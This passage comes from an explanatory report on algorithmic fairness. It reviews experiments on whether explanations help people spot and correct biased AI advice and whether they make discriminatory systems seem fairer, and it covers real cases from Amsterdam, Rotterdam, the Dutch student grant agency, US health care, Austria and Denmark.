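The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before seeing any applicants, they stated which types they favoured, and these preferences had about the same effect with either model or with none. Giving them a fair model therefore removed one source of bias but not their own.

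This experiment tested human oversight rather than explanations. Everyone who received advice also saw how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade and learned whether the model could discriminate, so the study cannot show whether this information helped. The generic model still influenced choices despite the explanation and warning.

The payments may have contributed, because most participants would have earned more by following either model than by relying on their own judgement, and nobody earned anything for treating groups equally. Real employers can create similar incentives. In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants described their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on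 discrimination* (2025), the Commission's EU Policy Lab recommended giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, which would be more informative than an explanation of one recommendation.

People can follow biased advice much more closely than these professionals did. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés with simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they also favoured candidates of that race up to 90% of the time. This experiment also didn't test whether explanations reduce the effect of biased advice.

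### A favourable result on parole decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. In their experiment, 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. The cases were based on the COMPAS records, altered so that every group had the same reoffending rate, and included photographs of faces.

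Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations and a fairness warning. The order of the three conditions varied between participants. The warning was a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased, which ethnic group the bias disadvantaged, and how much each feature contributed. Such a chart shows bias more directly than a heatmap or a list of influential features because it describes how the AI treats groups instead of explaining one decision.

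No AI produced the recommendations or the warnings. Daish and colleagues made exactly half of the recommendations right, and generated the warnings with random numbers so that half showed high bias and half low. This let them control what participants saw, but it also meant that the warnings gave no real information about which recommendations to distrust.

The researchers measured bias as the absolute difference between each participant's results on men and women, or on Black and white candidates. The table shows the average gaps in accuracy, in percentage points. The last row shows the calculated average gap that would arise by chance if participants had no bias and got 60% of cases right.

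| Measure | Alone (8 decisions) | With AI (16 decisions) | With AI and warnings (32 decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy gap by sex | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Accuracy gap by ethnicity | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected by chance | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The gaps fall steeply, but they would have fallen almost as steeply if the warnings had done nothing. A participant who judges four men and four women, and gets one more of the men right, has a gap of 25 points. With 16 men and 16 women, one extra correct answer makes a gap of only 6 points. If p is the chance of a correct answer and n the number of people judged in each group, the average gap from chance alone is approximately

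0.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Quadrupling the number of decisions therefore halves the expected gap. The formula slightly overstates the gap for small n, so the table gives exact figures. Daish and colleagues ignored the direction of each gap because real biases in opposite directions can cancel out. If they had kept the direction, chance gaps in favour of men would also have tended to cancel out those in favour of women.

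The observed gaps are slightly smaller than expected by chance in all three conditions. This would happen if some cases were easy and others hard, since results then vary less than if every case had the same 60% chance of a correct answer.

Daish and colleagues report that they ran a simulation with synthetic data before the experiment and found that the variability from the different numbers of decisions was not significant. The paper gives no figures from the simulation, and the reported result is hard to reconcile with the calculation above. With 48 participants, a fall from 27 to 14 points would usually be statistically significant by itself.

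Other results also fit the chance explanation. The gaps by sex fell about as much as those by ethnicity, although participants were warned only about ethnic bias. The gaps also fell when participants received recommendations without warnings, even though those recommendations were right only half the time. All ten gaps in the published results (five measures each for sex and ethnicity) fell with each increase in the number of decisions.

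One measure that does not depend on gaps between groups also improved. The average share of each participant's parole denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% with warnings. But the 45% is suspiciously low. Half of the candidates had reoffended, so participants who got 60% of all cases right must have been right in more than half of their denials taken together. The low average suggests that it was strongly affected by people who denied parole only once or twice, or never. With 32 decisions each, there would be fewer such people.

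The warnings did not significantly change how often participants agreed with the AI's recommendations (58.9% without warnings, 56.6% with them). Participants also found the system harder to use with the warnings. When asked, they correctly identified the amount of bias 65% of the time and the disadvantaged group 60% of the time.

The paper does not compare each participant's 16 decisions under high-bias warnings with their 16 under low-bias warnings, a comparison that would have avoided the problem with unequal numbers. Its results therefore don't establish whether fairness warnings improve decisions.

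### What separates success from failure

Most of these experiments used explanations that show which features or areas influenced a prediction, and a different kind may work better. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023), 26 people predicted incomes and classified biographies while thinking aloud. Feature-based explanations did not improve their decisions and made them rely more on the AI's wrong predictions.

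The alternative was to show two similar cases from the training data, with the model's prediction and the correct answer for each. These examples reduced reliance on wrong predictions, and participants who saw them did better than either people or the AI alone. This is probably because someone who sees that the model misjudged two similar cases has reason to doubt it on the current one. With a list of features, people can spot an error only if they already know how those features should count.

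The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. An earlier experiment that Chen and colleagues cite found explanations based on examples less useful than those based on features. Neither result is about bias against a group, which two examples could easily fail to show.

An explanation of one decision cannot show how often a model refuses women or misdiagnoses older patients. A reviewer needs separate figures for each group, which Goyal and colleagues disclosed to participants. The figures alone did not make decisions fairer, perhaps because knowing that a model approves too few women doesn't show which women to approve. Participants also judged applicants one at a time and never saw the whole pool, which made this choice harder. Explanations may have helped by showing where gender or college had counted against someone. Giving participants both figures and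 explanations did no better than giving them neither, so the best evidence for stating group outcomes is that it makes explanations less harmful.

An organisation that can calculate those figures and has enough access to the model may be able to correct it instead of asking each reviewer to compensate.

Explanations have not proved useful even to experts in the task. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a prediction and an explanation, but the last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors chose drug doses. AI advice strongly influenced them, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. Their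 clinical experience was unrelated to their decisions with AI. Neither test used deliberately biased advice.

Knowing how models fail may help people correct biased advice more than knowing the task does. A clinician can know a great deal about pneumonia without knowing that a model can estimate a patient's age from the bones in an X-ray. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had the medical knowledge to see that the heatmap was highlighting the wrong areas, but most did not know that this kind of bias was possible. None of these experiments compared the decisions of professionals trained to recognise such shortcuts with those of untrained professionals.

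## Whether explanations make AI seem fairer than it is

An explanation can change how fair people think a system is without changing how the system treats anyone. When a model is discriminatory, an explanation that lowers its fairness ratings has improved people's judgement, and one that raises them has made it worse. A change in ratings therefore means little unless we know how fair the system was, and many experiments involve no real system. Daish and colleagues note that even studies of explanations designed to convey fairness usually measure perceptions rather than decisions.

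People can also mean different things by "fair". *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) distinguishes distributive justice (who gets what), procedural justice (whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial) and interactional justice (whether people receive adequate explanations and respectful treatment). If a bank refuses an applicant but clearly explains why, she may reasonably say it treated her more fairly than if it had given no explanation. She is mistaken only if she also concludes that the bank's model treats women and men alike when it doesn't.

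### Four ways to explain a biased prediction

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help people recognise a biased model. They trained two models on COMPAS records to predict reoffending. The first counted being Black as evidence of higher risk. The second, trained on data altered to reduce this bias, gave race almost no weight. The researchers recruited 160 US crowdworkers and showed each of them one model and one style of explanation:

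- Influence: how strongly each feature counts for or against a prediction of reoffending.
- Demographic: for each category, such as an age group or race, the share of people in the training data who had the predicted outcome.
- Sensitivity: changes to this defendant's details that would reverse the prediction, including a change of race.
- Case-based: the share of people with identical details who had the predicted outcome, or the most similar person if nobody was identical.

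The influence and demographic styles describe the model or its data as a whole, while the other two justify a single prediction. All four styles come from *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), in which Binns and colleagues wrote explanations by hand for fictional decisions. Dodge and colleagues generated their explanations from working models, so they knew which predictions depended on race.

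Participants rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7, and they correctly rated the less biased model as fairer. Dodge and colleagues suggest using whole-model explanations to evaluate a model, but they report no test showing that these exposed the biased model better than the other styles. Everyone saw an explanation, so the experiment also cannot show how people would have rated the models without one.

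The results for single cases are clearer. Participants gave lower ratings to predictions that would have changed if the defendant's race had been different. The gap was larger with the two styles that justify a single prediction, especially sensitivity explanations, which explicitly show the effect of race.

Participants' reactions depended on their existing views. A third considered it fair or neutral to use race to predict crime, and this group did not rate the biased model as less fair than the corrected one. A sensitivity explanation that mentioned race lowered fairness ratings only among people who already objected to using it. People who trusted machine learning generally gave higher ratings, particularly when they saw an explanation of the whole model.

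Case-based explanations were rated somewhat lower than the whole-model styles, although the difference was only marginally significant. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 others, of whom little more than half reoffended. This doubt was reasonable, because for 24% of the test cases, the identical people in the training data were split almost evenly between those who reoffended and those who didn't.

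The experiment made bias easier to find than it would be in practice. Race decided the biased model's prediction in only 23 of 1,056 test cases, but Dodge and colleagues showed each participant two of these cases among their six. Someone who picked six cases at random would have about a one in eight chance of seeing any. Most people would see only explanations in which race made no difference, and might conclude that the model was fair.

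### Changing the ratings without changing the model

*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of earlier research, describes an experiment in which explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that a distribution was unequal and raised it when they helped people see that it was equal. In both cases, the explanations improved people's judgments. But a company can also change fairness ratings by presenting an explanation differently, without changing the model.

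Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, showed 818 people charts explaining a model's loan recommendations. In tests, the original model approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. A second model had to approve men and women, and older and younger people, at similar rates. The table shows the effects of three changes, measured in standard deviations. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average person to about the 58th percentile.

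| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit figures to a chart of the biased model | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with the fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Using a busier chart of the biased model instead of a simpler one | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first two changes improved people's judgement. Clearer figures made them more suspicious of a biased model, and they trusted the fairer model more. The third change, a busier chart, made their judgement worse by reducing perceived bias nearly as much as correcting the model did. It barely affected understanding, so a company that tested only whether customers understood its charts would not notice the problem. However, the measure of perceived bias also covered whether people thought the model used unnecessary features or left out necessary ones.

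Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, less often than if it had predicted that everyone would pass (94.8%).

The 83 participants each reviewed eight candidates. One group saw little more than a candidate's profile and the prediction, another also saw the model's accuracy, and a third also saw charts of the candidate's grades and other details, along with three similar candidates. All this information was correct, but the display showed the similar candidates' real exam results instead of the model's predictions for them, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

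People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other two groups. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group with the least information rated the model's fairness on race 3.9 on average, while each of the other two groups rated it 4.8. The higher ratings were less accurate, because the model used only race and gender. The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement, because race was one of four fairness questions and the other three showed no significant differences.

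Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's bias. Their experiment shows the danger of adding details irrelevant to bias, but it does not show that people ignore a direct statement that race decided the outcome. In Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment, explanations that named gender helped people notice bias.

### Ratings of imaginary decisions

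Several larger experiments found that explanations raise perceived fairness, but the decisions in them were invented rather than made by a model, so the results cannot show whether anyone's judgement improved.

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany about decisions on a refugee's request to move, a nursery place and a university application. Participants rated decisions as fairer when the authority gave reasons specific to the case than when it gave none or only stated the general rule. Specific reasons raised the ratings of automated decisions more than those of human decisions, and in some cases nearly eliminated people's preference for human decisions.

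In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a survey experiment with 921 responses to imaginary job rejections. An explanation made the outcome, the process and the personal treatment seem fairer, whether a human or an AI made the decision. It also made people more willing to recommend the employer.

*Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026) reports an experiment in which 224 people rated the decision procedure as less fair when a human and an AI decided together than when either decided alone. Explanations improved the ratings somewhat but did not make up for the difference.

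The content of an explanation also affects how fair a decision seems. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that people rated hiring decisions as more unfair when the explanation was openly discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when no explanation was given. The paper notes that real employers would avoid giving a discriminatory explanation because it would expose them to legal action. Applicants are therefore unlikely to see the kind of explanation that would best warn them of unfair treatment.

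People also tend to rate a decision as fairer when it benefits them. Pfeuffer and co-authors varied both the outcome and the transparency of AI decisions in an experiment with 929 people, and a favourable outcome was the strongest single predictor of perceived fairness. A company that surveys only its successful applicants could therefore get high fairness ratings for a discriminatory system.

### What benefit recipients want and what others assume

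Most participants in these experiments were not people the system would judge. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) used three studies of 3,249 people in the US and the UK to test whether that matters. The Max Planck Society publicised the studies in *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025).

In the first two studies, participants compared a public servant with an AI that would decide benefit claims faster but usually reject more people wrongly. They rated their preference from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while others predicted the other group's answers. The table gives average differences in points.

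| Comparison | US, 987 people | UK, 1,462 people |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients' willingness to use AI, compared with non-recipients' | −5.9 | −5.7 |
| Non-recipients' prediction for recipients, compared with recipients' real answers | +6.4 | +4.2 |
| Recipients' prediction for non-recipients, compared with non-recipients' real answers | −4.8 | −0.9 |

The US sample represented the population by age, sex and ethnicity, and 20% received benefits. In the UK sample, about half received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Recipients and non-recipients differed modestly in their willingness to use AI, but non-recipients missed most or all of the difference. In the US, they predicted that recipients would be about as willing as non-recipients were. In the UK, they recognised only about a quarter of the difference, even though the researchers paid them for accurate predictions.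 Non-recipients who had claimed benefits before or knew a recipient were not noticeably more accurate.

In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Recipients and non-recipients cared about accuracy to a similar degree, but recipients gave speed only about half as much weight as non-recipients did.

Dong and colleagues also told some UK participants that people could appeal to a public servant. These participants believed that an appeal was possible, but the option had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to let AI decide. The Max Planck Society reported that the right of appeal slightly increased trust, which overstates the paper's result on willingness.

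The surveys asked about preferences and did not test explanations or measure perceived fairness. They are still relevant to designing explanations, because public approval can hide objections from the people affected. Recipients' greater reluctance was also reasonable, since nearly all the AI systems they considered made more wrongful rejections than public servants did.

### The argument that explanations pacify people

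Correll and colleagues refer to explanations that "soothe" people without helping them assess a system. The worry is that such explanations discourage people from objecting to unfair treatment. The argument has four premises:

1. Some people whom an AI system judges have good reason to object.
2. An explanation can make an unfair system seem fair to them.
3. The organisation chooses the explanation and has an interest in a reassuring one.
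4. People who think a decision was fair are less likely to challenge it.

It follows that explanations can reduce justified complaints and leave the discrimination in place.

Some AI systems are biased, so some people have good reason to object to them. Some explanations can make an unfair system seem fairer, as Correll and colleagues show with a model and Kaufman and colleagues show with charts. But clearer charts made people more suspicious of the biased loan model, and sensitivity explanations drew attention to the role of race.

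Organisations have the means and the motive to choose reassuring explanations. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a lender that could tell an applicant either that she would have got the loan if she belonged to another demographic group, or that she would have got it with twice the income. DiCE, a tool for generating counterfactual explanations, lets the provider choose which features may appear, so a provider can ensure that explanations never mention demographic features. Malin and colleagues recommend explanations partly because they can counteract applicants' resistance to AI, which is useful to an employer whether or not the resistance is justified. Aïvodji and colleagues' work on fairwashing shows that organisations could mislead people on purpose, but none of this evidence shows how often they do.

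The link between perceived fairness and complaints has the least support here, because the experiments measured ratings, trust and intentions, and none of them counted appeals or complaints. Someone who sees nothing wrong with a refusal will plausibly not dispute it, but people also stay silent because an appeal takes time or seems hopeless. Some may object more effectively once they know the reason for the refusal. To test the link, researchers would have to give different explanations to people whom a system had wrongly refused and record how many appealed.

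### Respect and the ability to contest

Explanations can also have value even if they never improve a decision. On this view, an organisation that makes an important decision about someone owes her an explanation because she is a person with her own interests. Explanations can also help people correct errors. For example, a defendant who learns that a risk score counted five earlier convictions can point out that she has only four.

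In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tried to separate these two reasons for valuing fair procedures. In their experiment, 1,919 US job seekers each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems. The systems differed in features including how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30% of the time), whether a human took part, and whether applicants could get an explanation or an appeal.

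A "meaningful explanation" made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and a right of appeal made them 15.6 points more likely. Human involvement added 27.2 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. People did not value explanations or appeals more when errors were common, though they should have valued appeals more if they valued them only for correcting errors. This is what we would expect if people partly value the respect a procedure shows them.

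There are other possible reasons. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt note that when a system makes many errors, people may doubt that appeals work. People may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate. In that case, the offer would make the system look better than it is, which would support the argument about pacification.

Older research on procedural justice is just as ambiguous. People judge a process as fairer when they get a chance to speak, even if it comes too late to change the decision. This suggests that people value being heard, but also that an organisation can satisfy them with a hearing that changes nothing.

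Respecting people therefore requires more than making them feel respected. If a bank refuses an applicant because of her ethnicity but tells her that her income was too low, it has deceived her, however considerate the letter seems. The respect view does not justify that explanation, and the argument about pacification is not an objection to telling her the real reason.

The two views conflict over explanations that are true but incomplete. Suppose a bank correctly tells a rejected applicant that her postcode counted against her, but doesn't tell her that the bank approves 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 10% from another. She can check the postcode and may be able to correct a wrong address. But she may also accept a refusal that she would have questioned if she had known the approval rates. The bank could tell her both the reason and the approval rates.

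## What happened when public bodies and companies used these methods

Amsterdam's welfare department chose an interpretable model to screen benefit applications, measured the model's errors by group, corrected a bias against people with a migration background and consulted benefit recipients. When the city tried the corrected model on live applications in 2023, the bias reversed, and the city abandoned the project.

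### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

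When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank records, call the applicant in or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworker's first check, flag fewer people and find more real errors among them. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flag was justified, a second would investigate and a third would decide on the application.

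Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with a readable curve for each feature. It used 15 features, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

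The city then had to decide what a fair result would be. The table shows the first model's results on four measures, using figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In the table, a wrongly flagged applicant is one whose application did not warrant an investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ÷ all applicants in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
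| Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model looks worse for Dutch applicants on the second measure and worse for non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The city chose the last measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It rejected the second measure because it thought that measure focused too much on the efficiency of the model's predictions and too little on their effect on vulnerable groups.

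A weakness of the chosen measure is that it can be equal for two groups whose false positive rates differ. It is the false positive rate multiplied by the proportion of the group that did not warrant investigation, and the published figures imply that this proportion was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had brought both groups to 13.70% on this measure, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant. The two measures are nearly equal when few applicants in any group warrant investigation, which was probably closer to the situation among real applicants.

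### How the correction worked and then reversed

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

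The city measured its caseworkers' mistakes too, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data for people with Western and non-Western nationalities, as the bank did in the earlier loan example. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

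The correction made things worse on measures and for groups that the city had not targeted. The difference between groups in how often a flag was wrong grew substantially. Better information can narrow one gap without widening another, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the case when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged before the correction, and the difference grew afterwards. The city did not notice because it had not included whether applicants had children in its bias analysis.

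In the pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. The table shows whom each process wrongly flagged more often.

| Process | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Almost equal | Men |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was barely better than caseworkers at identifying the right ones. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

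The city's own account is more favourable. According to the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, which affects how well anyone can compare the two methods.

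On bias, the two accounts may be compatible. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The evidence of bias would be stronger if wrongful flags were more common than in this example. A city can reasonably stop a project because it cannot rule out discrimination, and the pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, gave roughly that reason.

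### Why the bias may have reversed

The training records may have contributed to the model's bias. The city admitted that deciding which past cases had warranted investigation was partly subjective, and the records covered only people it had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers flagged Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, investigators would have confirmed a smaller share of those cases. A model trained on the results could then learn to treat features common among non-Dutch applicants as signs of risk. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why the first model was biased against non-Dutch applicants even though caseworkers had been biased against Dutch ones.

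The training data also contained an unrealistically high share of cases that warranted investigation. They made up more than half of the records, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. In data where half of the cases are positive, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means a 56% chance that an investigation is warranted. If the true share among applicants is 7% and the two kinds of case otherwise look the same as in training, the odds fall to 0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.096, which is a 9% chance. A threshold of 0.56 would therefore send many people to investigators for little reason.

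Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the reversal by nationality harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, because its fixed weights came from old investigations and the people applying in 2023 may have differed from those in the records. Chance may also have contributed, given the size of the pilot.

The data are too limited for a firmer answer. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them, and the journalists received only totals. They had to trust those totals, but saw no sign of manipulation. The city could not recreate its original split between training and test data. Some figures for the corrected model also differed from those in the city's earlier bias report by more than rounding would explain, though the overall findings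 were the same.

The totals covered eight groupings, including sex, citizenship and parenthood, but not combinations of them. They therefore cannot be used to test a warning that Hans de Zwart, an adviser to the city, gave before the pilot. He said that reweighting by nationality could leave the model unfair to women with a migration background, or to such women in particular districts, and that this would be hard to detect.

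### The objection to the project itself

The city had presented its plans in late 2021 to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected that using year of birth as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and the city removed age and several other variables. Explainability helped the council contest the system because members could see which variables it used.

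But the council also wanted the project to stop. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so it considered it disproportionate to use everyone's personal data. Reducing the gaps between groups would not have answered this objection. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and Deloitte all approved the project, and the city went ahead.

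openresearch.amsterdam presents the consultation as a success because the city used the advice to improve the model. That is true of the variables, but the city did not follow the council's main recommendation until its own pilot had failed. De Zwart also questioned the purpose of the system, asking why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

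Stopping the model did not make the process fair, because the work went back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said that recipients had always considered the existing process discriminatory.

The public record is not a reliable guide to what happened either. The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but does not mention the reversal. It still says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

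### Rotterdam, Dutch student grants and US health care

Rotterdam's welfare model was harder to interpret than Amsterdam's because it used XGBoost, an opaque method. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it scored recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch and singled out single mothers with a migration background. The journalists' 2023 investigation led the city to suspend the system. Rotterdam told them that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

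An interpretable model can still discriminate without anyone noticing for years. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule to decide whom to check for improper claims. It gave higher risk scores to students who were in vocational education, were younger or lived near their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues report in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) that the rule scored more than 350,000 students and indirectly discriminated against those with a non-European migration background. This went unnoticed for over ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

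Anyone at the agency could have read the three features, but the rule did not show how common they were among students of different origins. Living near one's parents was a proxy, like postcode in the bank example.

A model can also discriminate because its developers chose the wrong outcome to predict. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted health-care costs as a measure of medical need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

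Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but one has trouble getting appointments, so her care cost $6,000 last year while the other's cost $10,000. A model that predicts costs accurately will rank her lower, and an explanation that attributes her low score to low past spending will be faithful. Comparing predicted and actual costs by race could also make the model look fair. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the health of Black and white patients with the same score, which required a measure of need other than cost.

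### The Austrian job-seeker model

In Austria, critics found a potential problem by reading the model. The public employment service developed AMAS, a system to predict job seekers' chances of finding work. People with a predicted chance above 66% would get less help because they were expected to manage without it. People with very poor chances would go to outside providers instead of getting the service's own support. When the service published a simplified version of the model, readers could see that being a woman or a non-EU citizen lowered a person's score.

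These weights did not show which errors the system would make in practice. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) tested the version for young adults on 678 job seekers in Vienna, using 30% of them to evaluate the results. This version added points for being a woman but subtracted many more if a woman had care obligations. It ignored men's care obligations. Among people who did not find work, the model wrongly predicted a high chance of finding work more often for women than for men, by 19 percentage points. These women would have lost support because their scores were too high.

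This does not contradict the critics, who were looking at a different version of the model. It shows that a lower weight for women need not cause the same kind of harm throughout the system. But the evidence is thin. Based on the published rates, the model put only about 17 women and two men in the high-chance group, and about half of those predictions were wrong.

The researchers then applied several bias mitigation methods to AMAS or to a new logistic regression trained on the same data. Gaps in the table are women's rates minus men's, in percentage points. The last column covers people who did not find work and so needed support.

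| Model | Accuracy | Gap in share given a high chance | Gap in share wrongly given a high chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, adjusted to equalise error rates | 64% | 2 | 4 |
| Logistic regression | 69% | 30 | 23 |
| With reweighted training data | 66% | 10 | 9 |
| With data transformed to hide gender | 64% | 9 | 6 |
| With a fairness constraint in training | 66% | 12 | 0 |
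| Adjusted to equalise error rates | 65% | 3 | 3 |

All the methods narrowed both gaps. Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most did so without compromising performance, but every corrected model was 3 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the original, a difference of only six to ten people in a test of about 200. A more serious problem is that AMAS was about as accurate as a model that predicted failure for everyone, since about 66% of the job seekers did not find work, and making such a model fairer does not make it good enough to use.

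Achterhold and colleagues also could not identify which cases or parameters the methods had changed. They wanted fairness methods to make their effects visible, because an employment service that corrected its model with such methods might treat men and women more equally but be less able to explain what it had done.

### Recruiters and an algorithm in Denmark

*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares recruiters, an algorithm and the two together. It uses records of 58,765 vacancies over 27 months from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, an algorithm has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they can check or skip.

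Their measure is the selection rate for women in the database divided by the selection rate for men. A value of 1 means the rates are equal.

| Candidates | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's top recommendations | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who checked them | 0.85 |
| Of these, from the recommendations | 0.79 |
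| Of these, from the recruiters' own later searches | 0.88 |

Recruiters who used the algorithm produced the most equal lists, even though the algorithm's own list was the least equal. Kaya and Bogers suggest that looking at the recommendations improved the recruiters' later searches. If so, this result is more hopeful than those of the experiments in which people followed biased advice.

However, recruiters chose when to check the algorithm's recommendations, often based on the job's difficulty and industry. The ratio for the algorithm's own recommendations was 0.71 in jobs where recruiters checked them, which implies roughly 0.68 in jobs where they didn't. The algorithm did not change during the study, so this difference of about 0.03 must come from the jobs or the available candidates. It is most of the 0.04 difference between the two groups of recruiters, so the benefit of combining people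 with the algorithm may be small or absent.

The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, not among those qualified for each job. Having more vacancies for electricians than for nurses would lower women's overall ratio even if recruiters treated every qualified candidate alike. But women were less likely than men to be contacted even in some fields where they were the majority, with ratios of 0.87 for nurses and midwives and 0.73 for childcare.

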